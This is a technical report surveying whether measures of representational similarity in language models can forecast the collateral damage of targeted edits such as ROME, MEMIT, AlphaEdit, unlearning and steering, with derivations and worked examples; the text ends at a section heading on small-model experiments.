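# Can representational similarity predict what a targeted model edit will break?

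## Targeted edits, collateral damage and the measures of similarity

A targeted edit is a change to a trained language model that is meant to alter only one fact, body of knowledge, skill or behavioural tendency. Developers make such edits because retraining a large model to correct an outdated fact or remove a private record costs too much. But the same weights serve many purposes, so an edit often unintentionally changes other outputs.

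In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used an editing method called ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-2-medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely. The usual test for side effects, part of a benchmark called CounterFact, misses this kind of damage. It measures how often the model still prefers the true answer to the newly installed one on questions about neighbouring subjects. Across the benchmark, ROME edits lowered this score only from 75% to 72%. When the researchers put the sentence stating the edited fact before each question, the edited model scored 11%, against 46% for the unedited model on the same prompts.

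Obama's birthplace and a museum are unrelated in meaning, but something inside the model might still connect them. At each layer, a language model turns its input into vectors of numbers, called representations. If two inputs have nearly the same representation, a change in how the model handles one could carry over to the other. The question is whether that similarity, measured before an edit, can predict collateral damage, which is the unwanted loss of knowledge, ability or behaviour outside the edit's target.

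### Four kinds of edit

The most studied edits change single facts, written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which first locates a fact and then rewrites it. To locate facts, they added random noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the original internal activations one at a time and noted which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers were decisive when the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

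ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of such a block as a lookup table. A key vector $k$, computed from the subject, goes in, and a value vector $v = Wk$, which encodes properties of the subject, comes out. To install a new fact, the method computes the subject's key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, and sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

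where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. It also shifts the output for any other key that overlaps with $k_*$ (after the weighting by $C^{-1}$), which is where the idea of forecasting damage from similarity gets its start.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J) and balances error on the new facts against error on the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that balance with a constraint. It multiplies the update $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. In principle, the block's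 output for those keys cannot change. But the guarantee covers only a sample of facts and holds only up to a numerical cut-off. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B's score on CounterFact's neighbouring facts still fell from 89% to 69% after 2,000 edits.

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge. The developer names a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data whose knowledge must stay. The ideal outcome is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Since that is usually out of reach, practical methods adjust the existing model. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse: it minimises $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ over the forget set, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to text $y$ after prompt $x$. This quantity has no floor. Zhang,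 Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the updates keep their strength even on examples the model has already lost, until it writes gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss flattens out once the forget-set text has become unlikely, so the updates fade. Random-label unlearning takes a different route and trains the model in the ordinary way on wrong answers to the forget-set questions, either random but plausible ones or a plain "I don't know".

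Narrow fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset, such as examples of one coding task or one style of reply. The developer doesn't first locate the weights to change, and gradient descent may alter all of them. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a direction $v$ to the model's activations at a chosen layer while it runs: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction is often the difference between the model's average activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly.

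### What counts as damage

Fact-editing papers usually score an edit in three ways, which the MEMIT paper illustrates with Michael Jordan. After an edit that makes Jordan a baseball player, the model should answer "baseball" when asked about his sport (efficacy) and when the question is reworded (generalization), but not start answering "baseball" for Kobe Bryant (specificity, also called locality). All three scores come from the edited model, so they can measure damage only after the edit is made.

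Some changes outside the target are welcome. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the language he speaks should become Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, count such a change as a success. They also found models that wrongly answered "Syria" when asked for DiCaprio's language, and that completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". In this report, "ripple effect" means any change outside the target, wanted or not. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the term only for side effects, and they separate side effects on other facts about the same entity from side effects on entities that are merely nearby in the model's hidden space. The distinction between wanted and unwanted changes matters for forecasting because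 a similarity score can at best identify facts that change together. Whether a fact should change is a matter of logic, and the score contains no information about that.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is harmful. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an edit moves the model's whole output for an unedited fact, and the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. Both measures ignore direction, so an edit that makes a true answer more probable scores as high as one that makes it less probable by the same amount. Unlearning studies often use perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which rises as the model assigns the text lower probability. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) checked perplexity against multiple-choice questions in one setting, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on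 passages from the same topic as the forget set rose about 3.5-fold, but accuracy on questions about those passages fell by only 3.6 percentage points, from 57.9% to 54.3%.

### Four measures of similarity

Three of the four measures use the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The measures differ in which vectors they compare.

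Text-embedding similarity is $\cos(e(x), e(y))$, where $e$ is a separate encoder model that turns a text into a vector. Su and colleagues used a small public encoder that produces 384 numbers per passage, and compared whole datasets by their centroids (average vectors). This measure takes the least compute and requires only the texts, so it works even for a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. However, the score is the same for every model, although two models may store the same facts quite differently. Turning such scores into numerical forecasts can also take more compute than calculating the scores. Su and colleagues trained their forecaster on the damage from as many as 90 completed unlearning runs for each combination of model and algorithm.

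Activation similarity is $\cos(h^{\ell}(x), h^{\ell}(y))$, where $h^{\ell}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ of the model being edited, taken before the edit. The user has to choose a layer and a token. In the version that Baser and colleagues call CLaRE, the token is the last one of the subject's name, and the layer is the last one that tracing experiments link to factual recall, about a third of the way up the model. The method needs access to internal activations but only a partial forward pass per fact. Because these models process text from left to right, the vector at that token cannot depend on later words, including the answer. Across the 11,427 facts in their collection, most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so a cosine of 0.5 is ordinary and doesn't indicate a special link.

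Gradient similarity compares the directions in which training would move the weights. Qin and colleagues define their version, GradSim, as

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

for questions $q$ with answers $a$ and model parameters $\theta$. A positive value means that a small step which raises the probability of one answer also raises the other, and a negative value means that it lowers it. Unlike the activation cosine, the score depends on the answers as well as the questions. It requires the full weights, a backward pass for each fact and one stored number per parameter. On Llama-3-8B, Baser and colleagues measured about 32 gigabytes per fact for GradSim against 16 kilobytes for CLaRE, and 0.92 seconds per pair against 0.31. The time difference is modest; storage is what rules out full gradients for a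 collection of thousands of facts. Gradient similarity also fits steering less naturally than the other edits, since steering does not update any weights.

Component overlap starts from the parts of the network. Let $A$ be the set of attention heads, neurons or channels that one task depends on, and $B$ the set for another. The overlap is then

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

To find the sets, a researcher disables components one at a time and records which ones hurt performance when disabled. This requires the ability to intervene inside the model and many forward passes, because a model like Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons. Gradient-based approximations need less compute. The result also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting a component as important.

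### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an edit puts five other facts at risk. For each fact, a forecaster predicts the share of test questions that the model gets right before the edit but will get wrong after it. The researcher then makes the edit and measures the actual share.

| Fact | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 |

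Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orderings. If there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a fact's two ranks and $n$ is the number of facts. The forecast swaps B and C but orders the rest correctly, so its rank correlation is 0.9. R-squared compares the values themselves. It is one minus the ratio of the forecast's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average every time. Here it is 0.74. Halving every forecast value would leave the rank correlation at 0.9 but lower R-squared to about 0.25. The ordering is enough to decide which facts to check first, but deciding whether an edit is safe to make requires the values.

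F1 applies to yes-or-no forecasts. If a fact counts as damaged at 0.5 or above, the forecaster flags A, B and C, and the damaged facts are A and C. Precision, the share of flags that were right, is 2/3. Recall, the share of damaged facts flagged, is 1. F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.8. Simply flagging all five facts would have scored 0.57.

### What a fair test requires

A forecast must use only information available before the edit, and methods that look alike can differ in whether they meet this requirement. Wang and colleagues use embedding similarity to choose which facts to examine, which is possible in advance. Their repair method then retrains the facts that changed most, which can be identified only after the edit.

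The test items should also be new to the forecaster. Su and colleagues sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, trained their forecaster on some topics and tested it on others. A random split would have put passages from the same topic on both sides and let the forecaster succeed by memorising which topics are harmed. The choice of test pairs also matters. Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of edited and unedited facts to cover a wide range of shifts already observed under one editing method. Spreading out the outcomes tends to raise a correlation above what a random draw of pairs would give, so their figures may overstate how well the score ranks the facts a developer would encounter.

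A similarity score has to add information about a particular pair of edit and item, beyond how fragile the item is and how destructive the edit is. This is the baseline that studies most easily neglect. Some items are fragile under any edit, so a list of how much each item suffered in past edits could produce a respectable correlation without measuring similarity. Su and colleagues saw signs of this, with some topics more vulnerable than others across forget sets. They also found that some forget sets spread damage unusually widely. Properties of the edit alone can also be quite informative. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.56, in a model designed for legibility, between how crisply a unit switches on and off and how far an edit to it leaks. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues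 (2024) found that a single edit with a method called KN pushed performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks they tried, which leaves no differences between tasks for similarity to explain.

The comparison can also mislead if the edits differ in strength. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that any edit is harmless if it is weak enough, so damage should be compared between edits that achieved their aim to the same degree. Su and colleagues handle this by dividing the rise in log-perplexity on the other text by the rise on the forget set. A ratio near zero means the unlearning was selective, and a ratio above one means log-perplexity rose more on the other text than on the forget set.

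## Why similarity should predict damage, and where the argument fails

The case for forecasting damage from similarity starts with a single step of gradient descent. Let $L_x(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $x$, and let $L_y(\theta)$ be its loss on another item $y$ that the developer wants to leave alone. One training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_x(\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on $y$ changes by

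$$L_y(\theta') - L_y(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_x(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_y(\theta) + O(\eta^2)$$

As with GradSim, the step helps $y$ if the inner product is positive and harms it if the product is negative. If the product is zero, the step affects $y$ only through terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. Both gradients come from the unedited model, so the effect can be predicted before the edit. This requires no assumptions about the architecture or about what $x$ and $y$ mean.

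By this formula, an ordinary training step on $x$ threatens items whose gradients oppose the gradient of $x$ and improves the most similar ones. Gradient ascent reverses the step, so it harms items whose gradients point the same way as the forget set's. The same similarity score therefore predicts opposite effects for fine-tuning and for gradient-ascent unlearning.

The inner product is also symmetric, so to first order, training on $x$ should affect $y$ as much as training on $y$ affects $x$. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this for one-step changes in log-probability. We can test the theory by swapping the edited item and the bystander. If the damage changes a great deal, the neglected terms must be large.

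### Activations supply only half of the product

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, where the gradient has a simple form. Such a layer multiplies an input activation $a$ by a weight matrix. Backpropagation then returns an error vector $\delta$, which records how the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs rose slightly. The gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, so for two examples

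$$\langle \delta_x a_x^{\top},\; \delta_y a_y^{\top}\rangle = (\delta_x\cdot\delta_y)\,(a_x\cdot a_y)$$

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), a paper on measuring what each training example contributes to a model, uses this identity to compute the product without building either gradient. Activation similarity covers only the second factor, so a forecast based on it leaves out the first, which can have either sign.

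Suppose that only the output layer is trainable and that the model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error vector is the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other. The model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 as the Louvre's city, and the developer trains it towards Rome, so the error is (0.9, −0.9). For the Eiffel Tower, the model correctly gives Paris 0.9, so the error is (−0.1, 0.1) and its dot product with the Louvre error is −0.18. For the Colosseum, the model correctly gives Rome 0.9, so the error is (0.1, −0.1) and the dot product is +0.18. If both landmarks have the same positive activation overlap with the Louvre, one training step harms the answer about the Eiffel Tower and improves the answer about the Colosseum by the same amount, even though an activation cosine would score the two landmarks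 identically.

Each token in a prompt contributes its own activation and error, so for real prompts, which contain many tokens, the product becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) shows that a single backward pass is enough to compute this sum for every pair of examples in a batch, which eases the problem of storing full gradients. CLaRE keeps only the activation half of one term in the sum. It can still work well if the omitted parts vary little from pair to pair, or vary along with the part it keeps. Whether either condition holds has to be tested, because neither follows from the algebra.

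### How a change in one answer reaches another

A loss can move without changing what the model answers. To follow an edit through to the answers, researchers look at logits, the scores that a model gives each token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a decomposition due to Ren and Sutherland, in which one training step on $(x, y)$ changes the log-probabilities for another input $x'$ by

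$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

On the right, $\mathcal{G}$ is the error at the edited example, which determines the logits that training pushes up or down. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, holds the inner products between the logit gradients of the two inputs and determines how the update on $x$ changes the logits for $x'$. The term $\mathcal{A}$ converts that change in logits into a change in log-probabilities and depends on the model's current prediction for $x'$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to answers of several tokens and finds almost the same form.

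Only $\mathcal{K}$ depends on both inputs, so it is the part that a similarity score is meant to estimate. But $\mathcal{K}$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its $\mathcal{K}$ has about 16 billion entries for a single output position. Reducing them to one cosine discards, among other things, which tokens gain probability and which lose it.

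Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, rearrange the same first-order argument so that the error drops out. If $\Delta f(x)$ is the change in logits on the edited example, the change on another example is

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \mathcal{K}(x', x)\,\mathcal{K}(x, x)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x)$$

They give an example from FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google. Correcting the model's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods in public relations made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. On the public-relations question, the fix lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which had no effect because both tokens had a probability close to zero. On the weight-loss pair, the same logits fell by only 0.26 and 0.40. But "duplicates" had led "not" by just 0.07, so its larger drop flipped the answer.

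The damage in this example depended on the share of the change that carried over and on the right answer's narrow lead. Similarity between the two questions can help predict the share that carries over. The lead depends only on the bystander, so a forecaster can measure it in the unedited model without comparing the questions.

Jin and Ren also note that representational similarity is exactly the right measure when training changes only the output layer, because the kernel then reduces to inner products of the representations that enter that layer. If other layers train too, computing the kernel takes one backward pass for every output position and vocabulary token, which is infeasible for a large model. They tried to learn a much smaller substitute for the kernel, which worked for BART0 but failed for FLAN-T5.

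### The leak of a ROME edit

ROME computes its new weights in one stroke and takes no gradient steps on them, yet its update has the same shape: an output direction times an input direction. Take a key $k$ that belongs to some other subject. Subtracting the old output of the edited layer from the new one gives

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\;(v_* - Wk_*)$$

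The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the edit makes to the layer's output for its own subject. For every other key, the output changes by the same vector multiplied by the fraction in front, which is the leak. A leak of 1 means the other subject gets the full change, and a leak of 0 means the layer's output for it is unchanged. The leak depends only on the keys and the matrix $C$, so a developer can compute it before choosing the new fact.

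The similarity in this formula differs from the ordinary cosine because of $C$, which measures how large keys typically are in each direction. For example, if keys have two coordinates, $C$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and the edited subject's key is $k_* = (10, 1)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.1, 1)$ and the denominator of the leak is $10 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$.

| Other key | Cosine with $k_*$ | Leak |
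|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0 |
| (10, −3) | 0.92 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| (0, 4) | 0.10 | 2 |

The key (10, −1) is almost parallel to the edited key but receives none of the change, while (0, 1) is nearly perpendicular to it and receives half. Keys in this space usually have a first coordinate of about 10, so a large first coordinate does little to identify a key's subject. ROME effectively divides each coordinate by its typical size before comparing keys, which turns the edited key into (1, 1) and the unaffected one into (1, −1), and these are perpendicular. The other two rows show that plain cosine can also miss the sign and size of the change. A key with cosine 0.92 receives the full change in reverse, and making a key four times longer multiplies the change it receives by four without altering the cosine.

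The numbers are artificial, but any model whose keys share a few large common directions will have the same problem. Comparing keys after correcting for $C$ fixes it. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) arrives at the same coefficient and shows that editing can be lossless only if it is zero for every stored key, which requires the corrected keys to be perpendicular to one another. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such keys, so if a layer stores more subjects than that, editing some of them must affect others.

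Even a correct leak accounts for only part of the damage. ROME's key, like CLaRE's vector, comes from the last token of the subject's name, so it cannot reflect the words that follow. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore have nearly the same key, and the leak between them is close to 1 even though only one answer should change. To address this, Meng and colleagues penalise changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a" when they search for the output $v_*$, hoping to preserve the model's general knowledge of the subject.

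The formula also treats one key at a time, so it misses how the Louvre edit probably made the model say Obama was born in Rome. The prompt mentioned the Louvre, and the leak at that position is 1 by construction. Attention in later layers can carry the altered vector to the position where the model answers, even if the leak between the keys for the Louvre and Obama is zero.

### Theory for unlearning

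The most developed theory for unlearning comes from Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. They measure damage by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, because deleting data legitimately changes some predictions. Their models are linear, and each input is a fixed feature vector that stands in for a representation.

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns gradient ascent on a single forgotten point $x_f$ in linear regression. Each step multiplies the model's error on $x_f$ by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ and moves the prediction for a retained point $x_q$ in proportion to the overlap $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on $x_q$ exceeds that of the retrained model by

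$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\, c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c = \left(\frac{(1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $n$ is the number of training points. If all feature vectors have length 1, a point with cosine 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times the excess loss of a point with cosine 0.3.

The inner product is squared here, unlike in the first-order formula, because fitting the model by least squares leaves the errors on two different points almost uncorrelated. The first-order term, which helps some retained points and harms others, therefore nearly cancels in expectation. The second-order term remains and is always harmful, so a point opposite to $x_f$ is harmed as much as one aligned with it.

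Because the constant $c$ does not depend on $x_q$, similarity ranks the retained points by how badly they are damaged, and that ranking stays the same throughout the run. But similarity does not predict the size of the damage, which also depends on $c$. With a learning rate of 0.05 and features of length 1, $c$ rises from about 2.5 after ten steps to about 33 after twenty, so the damage grows thirteenfold.

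Proposition 3.2 turns to random-label unlearning in logistic regression, with more feature dimensions than training points. Leaving out weight decay, the gap between the unlearned and the retrained logit of a retained point is exactly

$$\langle\theta_T, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_{\mathrm{retrain}}, x_q\rangle = \alpha_q^{\top}\big(z^{F}_T - z^{F}_0\big), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^{\top})^{-1}X_F x_q$$

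where the rows of $X_F$ are the forgotten points and $z^F$ holds their logits. Every update lies in the space that the forgotten points span, so the damage to $x_q$ depends on its projection onto that space. With one forgotten point, $\alpha_q$ is $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle / \langle x_f, x_f\rangle$, the same expression as the ROME leak with $C$ removed.

When several points are forgotten, comparing averages can badly mispredict damage. Suppose the forget set is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The point (1, −1, 0) has cosine 0 with their average, but it lies entirely in the space they span, and its logit changes whenever the two forgotten logits change by different amounts. Su and colleagues compare datasets by their average text embeddings, so their score could miss this kind of damage if a forget set is varied enough.

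Weight decay adds a term that shrinks all logits towards zero. If the random-label run continues to convergence, this term dominates, and the model ends up assigning nearly equal probability to every class, even on points far from the forget set. Damage is therefore local only while the run is short. Dolgova and Stich argue that short runs are the relevant case, since developers usually stop random-label unlearning after a few epochs.

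Many unlearning methods also train on retained data to repair the damage. According to Proposition 3.3, if the developer trains on the whole retain set until convergence, with very weak weight decay, the model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training point. It can still differ on new points. If a new point is a combination of retained and forgotten points, $x_q = X_R^{\top}v_R + X_F^{\top}v_F$, its logit differs from the retrained one by $-\langle\theta_{\mathrm{retrain}}, X_F^{\top}v_F\rangle$. This error arises because the random labels have forced the logits of the forgotten points to zero, which also changes the logit of any new point partly built from them.

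For example, let the retain set be the single point (1, 0), with a logit of 2, and let the forgotten point be (0.6, 0.8). The retrained model has the weights (2, 0). Unlearning with repair must give the retained point a logit of 2 and the forgotten point a logit of 0, so its weights are (2, −1.5). The two models give the same output on the retained data, but the new point (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with the forgotten point is 0.96, gets a logit of 0.7 from the unlearned model and 1.6 from the retrained one.

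The same example shows how similarity scores can miss damage. The new point (0.8, −0.6) is exactly perpendicular to the forgotten point, yet its logit rises from 1.6 to 2.5, a change of the same size. Once the repair has fixed the model's behaviour on retained data, the model can change only in directions those data do not cover, and the two new points extend equally far along that direction. Measuring only the cosine with the forget set would flag one point and clear the other. In Proposition 3.3, proximity to the forget set and distance from the retain set both matter. Checking the retained examples would reveal no damage. Dolgova and Stich also tested the theory on image classifiers.

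### Where the approximations break down

The first-order argument covers one small step, while real edits take many steps or one large one. It can severely underestimate the damage to facts that the model knows well, because the loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, and a large edit can move the model to where the loss is steeper. Suppose the model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.999. The slope of its loss is then only 0.001 per unit of log-odds. If an edit lowers the log-odds by 8, the first-order forecast is a rise in loss of 0.008. The actual rise is about 1.4, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.25.

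Over many steps the kernel itself changes, because training alters the features it is built from. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure remains stable. Training mostly amplifies existing features, so the initial model's kernel remains a usable guide to the whole run. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* likewise relies on a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly constant. If this stability holds for edits too, a score from the original model could still rank the damage correctly after many steps, even if its estimate of the size is wrong. But the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and the original features seem much less likely to survive gradient ascent, whose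 loss has no floor.

The argument also depends on the optimiser. Most developers train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. The first-order change in the loss on $y$ is then the inner product of $\nabla L_y$ with the rescaled update, which can differ from the inner product of the raw gradients, even in sign.

Cosines also discard the lengths of the vectors. Within one edit, the length of the edited item's gradient is the same for every comparison and cannot affect the ranking, but the length of the other item's gradient can. An item with a cosine of 0.2 and a gradient of length 10 changes two and a half times as much as one with a cosine of 0.8 and a gradient of length 1, but GradSim would rank the second item higher. Dropping the length does stop well-known facts, which have tiny gradients, from looking safe by default. But it would be better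 to use both the cosine and the length, which come from the same backward pass.

Activation measures also assume that a small change in a representation has a small effect on the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this at the model's last step, where the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into logits. This matrix amplifies some directions of the state much more than others. Xu took the 5% of directions that it amplifies least, replaced the state's component along them with its average value, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The experiment covered ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to eight billion parameters, and used 1,024 web documents for each.

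In all ten models, changes along the weakest directions moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities and the next-token loss several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% after random changes. This happens because the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates, and the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, is sensitive to that difference. For example, "cup" and "glass" are both plausible after "She poured the milk into the", so a slight shift between them can decide the next word. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect on the prediction, and large changes among the thousands of implausible words hardly affect it.

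This is a difficulty for methods that assume a small change in the representation is safe, and Xu names AlphaEdit as one of them. It also means that two very close final states can lead to different predictions. In the typical document, the loss rose no more than after a random change, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for most of the total excess. An average over many items would hide such damage, and an average similarity could hardly predict it. However, Xu did not test any editing method or similarity score directly, and the experiment concerns only the final hidden state. CLaRE takes its representations from much earlier in the model, and the many layers that follow could dampen or amplify a difference.

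### When intermediate similarity does the most harm

So far, more overlap has meant more effect, at least when everything else stays equal, but in one well-studied setting it does not. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear model that learns one task perfectly and then learns a second without access to the first. The model has more parameters than it needs, and a single set of weights could solve both tasks. Forgetting is the error on the first task after training on the second.

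Let each task consist of one input vector of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between the two. If the vectors are identical, the model already solves the second task, makes no update and forgets nothing. If they are perpendicular, it makes an update, but the update has no component along the first vector. Between these extremes there is both an error to correct and an overlap through which the correction spreads. The error on the second task is at most proportional to $\sin\theta$, and the fraction that carries back to the first is $\cos\theta$. Averaged over the two tasks, forgetting is therefore at most

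$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals 1/8. For tasks with many inputs, Evron and colleagues use principal angles, which describe how two subspaces are tilted against each other. They prove that forgetting is zero for every set of labels if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues concluded instead that more similar tasks cause more forgetting, which Evron and colleagues attribute to a looser bound.

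The most harmful angle also depends on how often the model revisits the tasks. After $k$ rounds of training that alternate between the two tasks, the first factor in the bound becomes $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$. With ten passes over both tasks, so that $k = 20$, the most harmful angle falls from 45 degrees to about 13, although the worst possible forgetting is by then below 0.01.

The peak in damage at intermediate similarity comes from assuming that the two tasks agree, and many targeted edits are designed to violate that assumption. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome contradicts what the model has learned about the Louvre, and the error to correct does not shrink as a bystander becomes more similar to the edited fact. In the example with two vectors, if the error on the second task is a fixed amount $e$, the change on the first is $e\cos\theta$, so the squared damage rises steadily with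 similarity. Gradient ascent behaves the same way in Dolgova and Stich's theory. Damage should therefore grow with similarity for counterfactual edits and unlearning, but peak at intermediate similarity when a developer fine-tunes a model on material compatible with what it already knows.

Even for compatible tasks, whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity depends on how overparameterized the model is. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) made the second task by randomly rotating the first task's inputs within part of the space. Let $\alpha$ be the share of dimensions that the rotation affects, so that 0 means identical tasks and 1 means a complete scramble. The model is more overparameterized when the data occupy a smaller share of the available dimensions. When that share is vanishingly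 small, the normalised worst-case expected forgetting is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which peaks at $\alpha = 1/2$. When the data fill the whole space, leaving the model no spare capacity, it is $2\alpha$, so forgetting rises as the tasks become more different.

The most different tasks remain the worst affected unless the data occupy less than a tenth of the dimensions. At a tenth, the general formula gives 0.06 for a half-scrambled task and 0.12 for a fully scrambled one. At a hundredth, the half-scrambled task stays at 0.06 and the fully scrambled one drops to 0.01.

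This is consistent with the earlier result because the angle that corresponds to "as different as possible" depends on how many dimensions the model has. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, which is the harmless case in Evron and colleagues' analysis. In two dimensions, they typically meet at around 45 degrees, which is the most harmful case.

Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits and then learned the same digits with a central square of pixels shuffled. A network with 400 hidden units forgot the most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, out of 28. With 20 hidden units, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it. Large language models have far more parameters than any single edit requires, which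 suggests that their forgetting should also peak at intermediate similarity. But the theory depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy in a linear model, and we can't infer that number from the size of a transformer.

If damage peaks at intermediate similarity, the rank correlation normally used to score forecasts can be close to zero even when similarity completely determines the damage. A weak correlation on a set of compatible fine-tuning tasks is therefore poor evidence that similarity is irrelevant, unless someone has also plotted damage against similarity.

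## Experiments in small models with known structure

Nobody knows in advance which facts share features in a large language model, so a similarity score is always an estimate. In a small model, researchers can choose the tasks or facts, set how similar they are, and then measure the damage. They can therefore test directly whether similarity causes damage and whether the damage peaks at intermediate similarity.

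### Image classifiers with adjustable similarity

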